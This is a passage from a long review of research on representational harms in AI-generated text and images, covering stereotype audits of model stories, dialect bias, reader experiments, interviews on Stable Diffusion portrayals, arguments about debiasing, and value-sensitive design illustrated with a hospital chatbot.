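In the stories without a power difference, the median ratio for racial minorities ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African names to 0.66 for Pacific Islander names, both in stories about work. White names had ratios of 1.25 at school and 1.34 at work. Characters with non-binary pronouns had a ratio of 0.10, and women had a ratio of 1.07. In the stories with a power difference, women tended to be the star student at school and the subordinate at work, so the ratio of 1.07 is not enough to show that the models portrayed them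 fairly.

Minority names became far more common when stories included a character who needed help. In the 75,000 school stories with a power difference, the models used "Maria" for the struggling student 13,580 times, equivalent to 18 per cent of the stories, and for the star student 364 times. They used "John" for the star student 5,239 times and for the struggling student 3,005 times.

Some of the published ratios are much larger, but they can mislead when one of the counts is very small. In their 2025 conference version, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude portrayed "Juan" as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. Two more portrayals as a star would have cut that ratio from 1,380 to 460 without making the overall portrayal noticeably better. The raw counts are more informative, and they still show a severe disparity.

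### Audits of newer models

All five of those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current models. Some of the older tests have also become too easy. One is BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark that checks, among other things, whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) cite a BBQ score of 99.7 per cent for a Claude Opus model and note that recent models rarely write anything overtly hateful. They asked 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to write stories.

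Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages. The models wrote about 650,000 stories, and three language models extracted the main character's other attributes from each one. The team then calculated the lift of each pair of attributes, which for Jewish characters and finance would be

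P(finance | Jewish) / P(finance).

If 4 per cent of all main characters and 12 per cent of Jewish main characters worked in finance, the lift for that pair would be 3. The researchers kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, and 247 people in the UK rated whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype.

Each of the 23 models produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations, alongside roughly 200 benign ones. All 23 associated non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries, 12 associated Jewish characters with finance, and three associated women with administrative jobs. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. More capable models did no better than weaker ones.

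These counts show that the associations exist, but they don't measure how often a user would see them. A lift of 2 can mean a rise from 20 to 40 per cent or from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The choice of raters matters too. About half of a model's harmful associations occurred in only one or two of the ten languages, much as Google's warnings varied between French, English and Italian. The association of rural people with illiteracy, for example, appeared almost exclusively in languages that the researchers connect with developing countries. British raters may misjudge how harmful such an association is, or miss one that people elsewhere would recognise at once.

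Female characters can remain rare even when models often leave gender unstated, an apparent way to avoid the conflict between accuracy and parity. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to continue a story in which a talking animal goes somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. They varied the animal and the setting and sorted 23,800 stories by the animal's pronouns. The models wrote "he" in 40.6 per cent of the stories and "she" in 2.2 per cent. In the rest, they used "it" or, rarely, "they", or avoided pronouns. When about 1,300 people completed a nearly identical story, 39.9 per cent made the animal male and 13.4 per cent made it female.

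The models differed widely in how often they made the animal male. GPT-5.1 did so in 65.2 per cent of its stories, while UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) gives 12 per cent for Olmo 3, which made 85 per cent of its animals neutral. Walsh hypothesises that developers use neutrality to avoid gender bias where the context is ambiguous, and that in doing so they have "basically erased female animal characters". Nobody outside the companies can confirm this. Whether calling a pig "it" erases women is also debatable, since that depends on what readers picture. The figures for animals with a gender are less ambiguous. About 5 per cent of those in the models' stories were female, compared with 25 per cent in the stories by people.

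*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines 594 stories that Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 wrote about everyday matters such as debt, friendship and online banking. When the prompt mentioned only "a person", with no age given, the main character was typically a younger adult, and middle-aged people were largely absent. Stories about older adults often dwelt on loss and familiar routines, and younger characters came to help, sometimes making the decisions as well.

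The tone was often warm. The sentence in the paper's title praises Margaret while implying that eagerness is surprising at her age, and a program that scores text for hostility would not flag it. Psychologists call this pattern benevolent ageism, which means treating someone kindly while assuming they are less capable.

The newer audits suggest that overt abuse and wrong answers on multiple-choice tests have become much rarer. Models still associate groups with particular occupations, portray people of unspecified age as young, and show others making older people's decisions. Female animals are nearly absent from their output, more so than from human writing. It is unclear whether racial omission has shrunk since 2023, because none of these three teams repeated the prompts of Shieh and colleagues. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and their makers have since released successors.

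### Flattening and dialect

A language model can mention a group often, in good roles and in kind words, and still portray its members as all alike. Researchers measure this flattening by generating many texts about each group and comparing how much the texts vary. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) reports that an early version of ChatGPT portrayed African, Asian and Hispanic Americans as more alike than white Americans. The result parallels a finding in social psychology that people see more variety in dominant groups than in subordinate ones.

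*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) found that when models adapted stories to different countries, they mostly inserted recognisable cultural markers into an unchanged template. Annotators found few of these markers insulting. GPT-4o Mini used stereotypical markers for 61 countries, and for 42 of those countries the average rating was neutral or inoffensive. Most of these stories would therefore pass a test for offensive language, and they might even score well on a count of cultural references.

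Flattening matters more when a model speaks as a member of a group, because companies and researchers sometimes use such personas in place of real people. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Venkit and others, who scored more than a thousand model-written personas for novelty and diversity and compared them with self-descriptions from 141 people in the United States. Venkit and colleagues concluded that the artificial personas can cause erasure. Liu and colleagues accept the concern but doubt that anyone can easily tell whether a set of personas is representative, since identities have so many aspects. The human sample also provides little evidence about people outside the United States.

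Research on dialect shows that a model can treat a group badly without naming it. Sociolinguists have long played people recordings of different dialects and asked them to describe the speaker. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method to text, giving models tweets with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English. The models of the time offered words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious" when asked directly about African Americans, but showed prejudice against the dialect when asked about the writers of the tweets. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that preference training had hidden the racism on the surface without changing the underlying stereotypes.

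*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) analyzes 144,402 responses from 19 models to short messages and self-introductions in both dialects. The stereotyping it reports matters in practice because companies and researchers use models to label text as angry or toxic. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds that the bias is worse when a model compares texts directly. An auditor who has a model rate one text at a time may therefore underestimate its bias when it ranks two applicants together.

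Retests have produced mixed results. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports on six models, all of which assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard English after a passage in African American English. When the models had to choose between two continuations, however, their results varied. Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 chose each about equally often, and Gemma-3 chose African American English 63.4 per cent of the time. A writer who wants help with a story in African American English would get noticeably different responses depending on the model.

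### What the audits miss

Auditors use fixed prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about a pig, because they can repeat them thousands of times and change one detail at a time. But few people use chatbots this way, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. The high scores on BBQ did not predict what models write in stories, and stories may be an equally poor guide to what models say in conversations about a job or an illness.

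Small details of wording can also change what a test measures. Sojib and colleagues asked for "a 500 word story about online banking for an older adult". This could mean a story that an older person would enjoy. Some of the differences they found may therefore reflect how the models write for older readers, which is also informative, rather than how they portray older people.

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that most audits leave out the user. They distinguish third-person audits, which examine how a model describes people, from first-person audits, which examine how it treats the person it is talking to. They propose situated interaction auditing, in which the auditor keeps a request the same but varies what it reveals about the user, through a name, a writing style or an explicit statement such as "I go to church". The auditor then compares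 the answers for richness of vocabulary, confidence of tone, omitted information, factual consistency and any recommended figures. This method could detect a model advising one user to negotiate a salary assertively while giving another only tentative suggestions, a difference that counting characters in stories would miss.

The proposal has five design principles. The requests must have the same meaning, and the clues must be ones that real users give. Auditors should test clues in combination as well as alone, imitate realistic conversations (over several turns if possible), and measure several outcomes. Abeliuk and colleagues want auditors to choose these outcomes in advance, because anyone who measures enough outcomes will find a difference in at least one. They tried the method with Chilean names on three models and nine kinds of task, and found systematic differences, most consistently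 in questions about employment.

First-person audits can be hard to interpret. A name such as María Quispe suggests both ethnicity and social class, so a difference in the answers cannot show which of the two the model responded to. Abeliuk and colleagues accept this because real names carry both. Some adaptation is also legitimate, as when a model gives a company's head of strategy more detail about business. In earlier studies, different clues to the same identity produced inconsistent results. Situated auditing also cannot replace third-person audits. The Algerian man in the Google search was not the user, and an audit of the results Google shows to Algerians would have missed the results about Algerians that it shows to other people.

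Most large audits now use a language model to assess other models' output, which adds another source of error. Simple labels are reliable. Finkley and colleagues checked their pronoun software against 200 stories they had labelled by hand, and it scored 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. Judgements about harm are less reliable. When Le Jeune and colleagues had the 23 models rate the same associations as the British participants, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62. The models' ratings understated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income, and overstated it for gender, which has received most of the attention in fairness research. Auditors who rely on these ratings will tend to overlook the groups that developers have already neglected.

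The choice of reference population can change a representation ratio several-fold. Female characters appear in 2.2 per cent of the animal stories, which gives a ratio of 0.04 if half of all animals should be female, and 0.16 if the standard is what human storytellers wrote. Leaving out the stories without a gendered animal raises these ratios to 0.10 and 0.20. The human standard is also weak because the respondents were readers of a data-journalism site, and because people themselves neglect female animals, so matching them is not an ideal.

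Liu and colleagues raise the same issue about a 2023 study of "geographic erasure", which compared how often a model completed "I am from" with each country's name to that country's share of the world's English speakers. They ask why the probabilities should match the distribution of English speakers and not, for example, that of the model's users. The choice of population depends on the purpose of the ratio. Census figures are suitable when the demand is for accuracy, but not when it is for recognition. For some groups, population figures barely exist. Shieh and colleagues had to use Wikipedia to estimate which names were Middle Eastern or Pacific Islander, because the voter records had no such categories.

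### Whether developers can remove the bias

Resnik argues that all attempts to remove harmful bias from current language models will fail, because the bias follows from how developers build them. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning a high probability to text that people have written. This does not separate three kinds of fact, which he illustrates with nurses. Nurses work in healthcare by definition. They are also likely to wear blue at work, which merely happens to be true but is an acceptable way to recognise a nurse. They are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which also happens to be true, but a guest should not infer from it that a woman in a dress is a nurse. In the training text, all three facts appear as words that occur together, and nothing marks the third as one the model should not use.

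Preference training does not solve the problem, in his view, because developers deliberately restrain it. They typically adjust the model to maximise something like

average reward − β × D(new model, original model),

where D measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved and β sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. With it, the model stays close to the patterns it learned from human text, including the harmful ones. Resnik compares the result to squeezing a balloon, where pressure in one place produces a bulge in another. The animal stories fit this description if Walsh is right that developers tried to avoid gender bias and lost the female characters.

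Resnik answers objections from reviewers and colleagues in his paper. One asked for evidence that biased models harm anybody. He admits that he found hardly any systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory, a gap that research on readers has to fill. But he replies that regulators would delay a drug on evidence of potential harm. Another asked how he knows that models don't learn to distinguish between different kinds of facts about nurses. He has no proof that they don't, but he puts the burden of proof on his critics. He adds that a model's good answers cannot settle the question, because Hofmann and colleagues found prejudice in models that gave good answers.

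This last reply makes the argument hard to test. If behaviour cannot show that a model has learned the distinction, only examining its internal workings could, and researchers understand those poorly. Resnik also grants that his conclusion depends on assumptions about training, in particular that developers use a huge and largely unselected body of text. A developer who chose the text more carefully might get a different result.

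The audits support part of his case, since models from ten companies share many of the same harmful associations, which suggests a common origin in their training text. But his argument implies only that some bias will remain, not how much, and the amount varies widely. GPT-5.1 made animals male more than five times as often as Olmo 3. Le Jeune and colleagues also found that instructing models to avoid stereotypical depictions tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, while instructing them to write diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

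## Studies of people who read, use or are described by model output

An audit of a model's text can show that the model often names struggling students Maria in stories, but not whether a teacher who reads those stories comes to expect less of the Marias in her class, or whether anyone named Maria objects to the portrayal. Researchers have studied these questions by running experiments on readers and writers, and by asking members of the groups portrayed what they think.

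### What it would take to measure the harm

Chien and Danks treat representational harm as a change in people's beliefs or feelings, and they note that psychologists already have questionnaires for many such changes. For example, the Social Phobia Inventory could detect a growing fear of confirming a stereotype, and the Perceived Cohesion Scale could detect a weakening sense of belonging to a group.

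One paper considers a conversation in which a user asks ChatGPT for famous footballers and it names Messi, Ronaldo, Neymar and other men. A girl who plays might conclude that she will never get that kind of recognition, and a boy might come to see the sport as belonging to men. A researcher could look for such effects with the four-question Perceived Competence Scale. A low score after the conversation wouldn't show that the conversation caused it, because the girl may have doubted herself already, so she would have to answer the questions before and after. The researcher would then have to guess in advance what she was going to talk about. Few users would accept a questionnaire around every chat, and those who did might not be typical. The company often doesn't know which of its users are girls or footballers, and many users would object if it asked.

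Some effects of model output, such as a girl giving up a sport, would take years to appear, and by then they would be hard to trace to one conversation. Chien and Danks suggest learning from research on how films affect their audiences and how courses affect students' sense of belonging.

They also warn that an effect can be trivial for each individual but serious for the group. If a model's stories lowered the share of women who apply for a type of job from 10 to 9.8 per cent, a million women would send 2,000 fewer applications. An experiment would need about 350,000 women in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop. The experiments so far have had between 100 and 1,300 participants, so they can find large effects but cannot rule out small ones.

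### Experiments on beliefs about occupations

Two of the most careful experiments on readers used search results rather than language model output. For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Douglas Guilbeault's team recruited a nationally representative sample of US adults, 423 of whom finished the task. One group searched Google for images of occupations, and another searched Google News for descriptions of them. Each participant in these groups searched for 22 occupations from a list of 54. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After uploading a result from each search, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with women (−1) or men (+1).

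Regardless of direction, the image group's associations were on average 0.06 stronger than those of either of the other groups. The text group did not differ from the control group. The difference was larger for some occupations. People who had read about the occupation "model" rated it −0.32, and people who had looked for pictures of one rated it −0.62.

This last result is weak evidence that language models are harmless, because the news descriptions were much less gendered than the pictures, and many did not mention gender at all. When a description did specify a gender, the participants who uploaded it gave ratings with an average strength of 0.35, compared with 0.41 for those who uploaded a gendered picture. The result also does not test the effect of reading a thousand stories in which nearly every doctor is "he".

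The team also gave participants an Implicit Association Test (IAT), which tries to detect associations that people don't report. Participants sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, words for women share a key with words for the liberal arts, and words for men share the other with words for science. In another round the pairing switches. People who hold the stereotype should be slower after the switch, and the score is

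D = (mean time with the switched pairing − mean time with the stereotypical pairing) / standard deviation of the times.

A person who averages 900 milliseconds in the switched round and 800 in the other, with a standard deviation of 250, scores 0.4 on the test. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group immediately after the searches. Three days later, it was still the only group to differ significantly from the control group. Psychologists dispute the test's reliability, and the team calls these results suggestive.

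Three days is also the longest follow-up in any of the experiments described here, so they don't show whether the effect fades over months or grows with repeated exposure.

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied beliefs about age with 459 participants. Online images show women as younger than men in the same occupations, although the US census finds no such systematic difference. Participants uploaded a picture of someone in an occupation, then estimated the average age of people in that occupation. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man.

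That figure probably overstates the effect of the pictures. The team randomly assigned participants to search for occupations or apples, but participants chose which picture to upload, and someone who thinks of librarians as young women may pick a young woman. The differences from the control group are also smaller, at 1.75 years lower for pictures of women and 0.64 years higher for pictures of men, a total of 2.4 years. A better comparison uses the control participants' own beliefs. Without seeing pictures of the occupations, they guessed 2.15 years lower for those they thought of as female. The corresponding gap in the image group was 0.84 years wider, so the search seems to have added less than a year to a bias people already had.

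The evidence on hiring in the same experiment is weaker. Control participants recommended younger recruits for the occupations they associated with women, but this pattern reflects their existing opinions, not an effect of the searches. The paper also reports that ChatGPT made applicants younger and less experienced when it wrote CVs for women's names, but no recruiters read those CVs.

Both experiments bear on the argument between accuracy and recognition. Engelmann and Susser's case against accuracy depends on the premise that repeatedly picturing doctors as men lowers women's standing, even if most doctors are men. The experiments support part of this, since people who saw gendered pictures reported more gendered beliefs. But Google's pictures showed more men than the census does, and nobody has yet compared the effects of exaggerated and accurate pictures. The participants also gave opinions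 about occupations, and believing that engineers are usually men is not the same as treating a woman engineer as an inferior.

### Whether corrections help readers

If stereotypes in a text can strengthen biased beliefs, a model's replies to those stereotypes might weaken them. Kiritchenko, Kerkhof and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* with 1,247 US participants, who each read ten short exchanges in the style of social media. The control group read only exchanges about neutral subjects such as hiking. The other three groups read five neutral exchanges and five that opened with a stereotype, such as that women are bad at science. One of these groups saw bland replies to the stereotypes, another saw factual rebuttals from ChatGPT, such as the share of science degrees that women earn, and the third saw replies to the effect that anyone, of any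 gender, can have the trait. All participants then took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) that paired women with family and men with careers.

The four groups' scores did not differ significantly. With roughly 310 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations but could easily have missed a smaller one.

Among participants over 35, those who read the factual rebuttals showed less implicit bias than the controls. Among younger participants, the group that read the rebuttals had the highest bias. Young women accounted for most of this difference.

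These subgroup results are fragile. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Kiritchenko and colleagues also use the word for differences at 8 and 9 per cent, including the one for young women. Splitting the sample by gender, by age and by both creates eight subgroups, and with two kinds of correction that makes 16 comparisons with the control group. At a threshold of 10 per cent, one or two of these would be expected to count as significant by chance. The result for older participants is stronger, at 1 per cent, but it would not be significant after adjusting for 16 comparisons. The results don't justify concluding that corrections harm young women or assuming that they help everyone.

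The five pairs of messages were also a weak treatment. The team did not check whether ChatGPT's factual claims were true, and one of its replies missed the point by answering the claim that women are bad at science with a defense of people who struggle with science.

Direct questions alone would have missed much of the participants' belief in stereotypes. When asked directly, participants mostly rejected stereotypes, agreeing with them at an average of 17 out of 100. Men agreed more than women did, yet women scored higher on the implicit test, and within each gender the two measures were unrelated. The team therefore added an indirect question. Half of the participants saw four harmless statements, such as a preference for sunny weather, and the other half saw the same four plus a stereotype. Everyone reported only how many statements they agreed with, so no one had to admit to agreeing with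 the stereotype. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who agree with it, so averages of 2.00 and 2.42 would mean about 42 per cent. By this method, 42 per cent agreed that women are better caretakers than men, and 11 per cent that men are better leaders.

Readers nevertheless rated both kinds of correction at about 64 out of 100 for effectiveness. Preference training could therefore teach a model to write corrections that raters find convincing but that don't change readers' beliefs.

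Counter-stereotypes can also backfire. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Rudman and Phelan in which women read biographies of people in untraditional roles, such as a female surgeon and a male nurse. Afterwards the women saw themselves less as leaders and showed less interest in traditionally masculine jobs. But Palffy and others found that counter-stereotypical role models increased young women's applications for technical jobs, although a similar approach did not attract young men to healthcare. A developer who raised the number of women doctors in a model's stories could not be sure how women would react.

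### Writers who accept a model's suggestions

Models also affect people who write with them, who may be writing about themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, could press a key to accept inline suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The rest wrote without suggestions.

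The model's first suggestions were Western. It suggested pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival. The first celebrity it suggested to Indian participants was never the one they ended up writing about. Its suggestions adapted once a writer had typed enough Indian context, but until then the writer had to override them.

Indians and Americans wrote more alike when they had suggestions from the model. The researchers converted each piece into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and compared the lists. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces on the same topic rose from 0.48 without the model to 0.54 with it, where 1 would mean identical. The researchers also trained a simple program to guess the writer's country. With suggestions, its accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent over all the topics, and from 82.9 to 60 per cent for the emails,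 where always guessing the larger group would have scored 55 per cent.

Some convergence is unsurprising, because both groups received suggestions from the same model. To measure how far each group moved towards the other, the team compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who did not. Suggestions brought the Indians closer to the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans closer to the Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small, but the difference fits the claim that the model shifts writing towards Western styles. Grammar does not seem to explain the difference, since suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

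One Indian participant, writing about Diwali without suggestions from the model, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lights, sweets, new clothes and "a time filled with happiness and warmth". The second version contains nothing false or insulting and would probably pass an audit for stereotypes. It resembles the model-written stories that put local markers into a standard template, except that an Indian participant submitted it as their own writing.

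The evidence that the model's suggestions changed what people chose to write about is weak. No participant in India named sushi as a favourite food without suggestions, and three did with them. Indian public figures appeared in 13 of 24 pieces written without suggestions and in 16 of 36 written with them. Agarwal and colleagues say the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

Two of their other claims should be stated more cautiously. Indians saved about 99 seconds per piece with the model and Americans about 71, a difference that was not significant. The team reports that Americans gained more efficiency, but this advantage appears only when the writing speed of participants who had suggestions is divided by the number they accepted, and Indians accepted more. The team also reports that Indians had to modify suggestions significantly more often, in 63.5 per cent of tasks against 59.4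 per cent. They tested this by drawing 100 random samples from the same data and treating each as a separate observation, which makes almost any difference look significant. The percentages varied by four or five points from one sample to the next, about as much as the gap between the groups.

The similarity scores have a milder version of this problem, because the team treated nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent although they all came from 118 people. The main finding is still credible because several methods support it. But the experiment covered a single session, and the team didn't check how the Indian participants wrote once the suggestions were gone. Suggestions may also influence opinions, as Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Jakesch and others in which people who wrote with an opinionated model moved towards its views.

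### What people object to in their own portrayals

Experimenters choose what to measure before they begin, and may choose things the group concerned cares little about. Interviews let people raise their own objections. Ghosh (2026), in *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations*, interviewed 14 users of the image generator Stable Diffusion from a range of countries. Each chose two prompts that matched their gender or nationality, such as "woman from Egypt", and looked at 50 pictures per prompt.

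Many of the complaints were about sameness. A Canadian of Asian descent saw only white men with beards and called it "pretty sad" that the country's diversity had disappeared. An Egyptian woman said the model seemed "stuck thousands of years ago". Women from several countries asked for a "person" and got men. Three non-binary participants felt the model had drawn them as women with a few masculine features, and one called the result "women-lite".

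The strongest reactions came from women from Mexico, Egypt and Venezuela. Some of their pictures were black squares, which the software displays in place of output it classifies as too sexual. Eight of the 50 pictures of Venezuelan women were black, and others showed women wearing few clothes. The Venezuelan participant was "too mad to talk" for several minutes. The interviewer had explained what the squares meant and that few other prompts produced them. This may have intensified the anger, but a person who learned the same thing from a newspaper would have reason to be just as angry.

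Ghosh also ran five focus groups with 25 Indians in late 2023, and first published the study in 2024 with Pranav Narayanan Venkit, Sanjana Gautam and others. The format followed 2023 work by Qadri and others. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, that work found that image models failed to produce cultural objects and repeated clichés about non-Western cultures. Ghosh's participants proposed the prompts, watched Stable Diffusion generate four pictures for each of the most popular ones, and discussed the results.

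Participants minded some stereotypes less than the model's failure to drop them when asked. When they requested an Indian woman and got someone who looked like a villager, few were troubled, since most Indians live in the countryside. They objected when a request for a woman from South Bombay, one of the richest districts in India, produced much the same image. Requests for Indian people in Western clothes still produced women in saris, and so did a request for Indian women in suits. "This is so demeaning," said one participant. Ghosh calls this pattern exoticism, in which a model exaggerates certain features of a culture at the expense of accurate detail, and considers it worse than ordinary stereotyping because users cannot avoid it by changing their prompts.

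Other objections depended on knowledge that a general audit would lack. Participants recognised the postures in a picture of "Indian dance" as Odissi, a classical form from eastern India, but the dancers wore their ornaments above the forehead, whereas Odissi headgear sits near the back of the head. A British or American rater would probably see nothing wrong with the dancers. In other pictures, women who looked to participants as if they came from one region wore saris from another. Ghosh calls this mixing "cultural misappropriation", which is a confusing term because nobody takes anything from anyone.

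### Where people disagree, and who was asked

Participants agreed that the pictures were poor, but agreed less on what good ones would look like. A middle-class man from an Indian city did not recognise himself in the rural scenes that Stable Diffusion produced, but thought they made "sense" because he was not typical of the population. He would have settled for one or two pictures in 50 that looked like his own life. His view is close to the accuracy standard, with a small allowance for minorities. Participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh also noticed the rural scenes.

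A woman from a small Indigenous community in Bangladesh found the pictures of Bangladeshi women fairly accurate but still felt erased. She said she understood that her people were a minority but was disappointed to find nobody like her in 50 pictures. If a community makes up 1 per cent of a country, even a perfectly accurate model that draws 50 people at random in the right proportions has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) of including nobody from it. She therefore has a claim only if justice requires some presence for small groups, whatever their share of the population.

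The pictures generated for "Indian breakfast" had a similar problem. Each mixed dishes from different regions on one plate. Participants would have preferred one region per picture, but India has far more cuisines than four pictures could show. One participant missed dosas, a southern staple. Another, a vegetarian from Gujarat, took offence at what looked like fried eggs, which other Indians eat every morning. Some participants found the brightly coloured markets plausible but overdone, while one from the south said that festivals there were usually much more muted.

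Ghosh warns against treating any interviewee as a spokesperson for a culture, since this would repeat the homogenising that interviewees complained of. The sample makes the warning necessary. Several focus-group participants objected that the model showed Indian festivals and weddings as Hindu, but the groups included no Muslims and only one person from the north-east. Ghosh chose not to recruit for particular identities, partly to avoid making marginalised people perform their marginalisation for researchers. That reason is considerate, but the decision left others to speak for Muslims about their omission. Participants also needed good English, and most of those in the focus groups used generative AI several times a week.

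Selection affected the 14 interviews as well. Most interviewees were women, so the complaint that "person" meant "man" came up more often than it would have in a balanced sample. The two white women, from the United States and Britain, raised no concerns about how the model showed them. Ghosh takes this as a sign that the model favors Western identities, but two people can provide only a hint of that.

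Ghosh sought quantitative evidence through a larger exercise, in which 133 people on the recruitment site Prolific chose 20 of 50 pictures of "a person" and ranked them by how well they matched expectations. One picture closely resembled the rest of the batch, making it among the most typical of the model's output. Of the 74 people who included it, 55 put it in the bottom two rows. Ghosh concludes that what users expect differs widely from what the model considers its best work. But a picture's resemblance to the others does not mean that the model rated it highly. The exercise shows that typical output can disappoint people, but it did not measure how often such output insults them.

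The pictures date from 2023, and newer image models may well draw an Indian woman in a suit. The interviews are more useful for deciding what an audit should check, such as whether a model drops a stereotype when asked or can distinguish between two regions' clothes. An audit could then count how often the model fails these checks.

Several focus-group participants said that the pictures reflected a Western view of India, and Ghosh worries that widely used models will spread misleading ideas of the country. Testing this would require an experiment with people outside India. Some would see the model's pictures, others would see pictures chosen by Indians, and both groups would be asked a month later what they believed about India.

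## The method of value-sensitive design and reviews of its use

Ghosh's interviewees objected to an image generator that was already in public use. Designers use value-sensitive design (VSD) to find such objections while they can still change the product. In conceptual investigations, they work out whom the product will affect and what the relevant values mean. In empirical investigations, they study the people concerned. In technical investigations, they examine how existing technology supports or hinders a value, or they design something new. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes 14 tools for this work. A team can carry out the investigations one after another, in parallel or in repeated rounds (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021, *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*).

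Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot, built on a commercial language model, that uses patients' records to introduce each patient to the staff on the next shift. Many of the patients are disabled. An early version describes one man as "suffering from profound deafness" and a woman who uses a wheelchair as "wheelchair-bound but cheerful".

### Stakeholders and values

The nurses and doctors who read the introductions are direct stakeholders, while patients, relatives and sign-language interpreters are indirect stakeholders. A disabled nurse who is also a patient at the hospital belongs to both groups. Indirect effects can reach more people than a team can study. Friedman and colleagues therefore suggest listing as many indirect groups as possible, then giving priority to those the product affects strongly, especially if a moral issue is involved, and to large groups it affects somewhat. The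 team should give reasons for including or excluding each group. It should also make participation safe, since a patient may hesitate to criticise the hospital that is treating them.

The team then lists benefits and harms for each group and connects them to values. Quicker handovers may make patients safer. A patient whom staff treat as less capable loses dignity, and one whose condition becomes known to a porter loses some privacy. VSD provides a starting list of 13 values, including privacy, autonomy, courtesy and freedom from bias. The list, reproduced in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026), does not include dignity, so a team that relied on the list alone could miss the main problem with the chatbot. Other projects start with different lists. *Responsible nudging for social good* (Capasso and Umbrello, 2022) takes its general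 values for AI health assistants from the principles of an EU expert group.

Designers also have their own values, which may differ from those the project has promised to support. Friedman and colleagues describe a team that built a simulation for planning land use and transport. The designers leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed to treating environmental and economic concerns even-handedly. The team held regular reviews to check that it did.

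For each important value, the team writes a working definition of a few sentences, drawing on philosophy where that helps. The hospital's team might write that an introduction respects a patient's dignity if it presents them as a person whose wishes and judgement count as much as anyone else's, and does not treat disability as a failing or a tragedy. This definition is close to the recognition standard. The team should expect to revise it after talking to patients.

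### Interviews and scenarios

Friedman and colleagues recommend interviewing people about a concrete case. An interviewer could show a patient an introduction, ask whether it is all right or not all right, and then ask why. Asking "What is dignity?" would probably yield little, because people use many concepts that they cannot easily describe. The patient's reasons can reveal a distinction that the designers had missed. In one of Friedman and colleagues' examples, an older person does not mind if a video system tells the family that somebody is visiting, but does not want them to know who the visitor is.

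An interviewer can also describe two opposing views and ask which is closer to the patient's own. For example, some people want staff to hear about their disability first so that nobody overlooks it, while others want it mentioned only if it affects their treatment. The interviewer can then change one detail at a time, such as whether the reader is a nurse on the ward, a receptionist or an insurer.

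A value scenario is a short story about how a technology might affect people's lives, including those of people who don't use it, after long and widespread use. Alexei Czeskis and colleagues wrote roughly 20 scenarios for phone software that lets parents monitor teenagers. In one, a father secretly installs the software on his son's phone and also learns things about the son's best friend that the friend's parents probably don't know. The son finds out, and his relationship with his father never fully recovers. The hospital's team might write about a man who answers slowly because of a speech impairment. The chatbot calls him "confused", the word passes from one admission to the next, and two years later doctors address all their questions to his sister.

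Participants can write scenarios too, and they may raise problems that a designer without their experience might not think of. Jill Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, among others, for stories about how a mobile phone could keep a homeless person safe. One young man replied that he didn't think phones kept homeless people safe, because someone who called the police about a crime might get beaten up for snitching.

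### From dignity to a testable requirement

A value such as dignity is too general for an engineer to build or test. *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* describes value-sensitive design as translating core values into standards, and standards into design requirements. Designers call the result a value hierarchy. Its middle level contains norms, which state what people or systems should do.

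| Level | Hospital chatbot |
|---|---|
| Value | Dignity |
| Norm | Introductions should describe a disability in words that the patient accepts, without adding judgements about it |
| Requirement | In 300 test records that state the patient's preferred wording, every introduction uses that wording, and none adds phrases such as "suffers from" or "but cheerful" |

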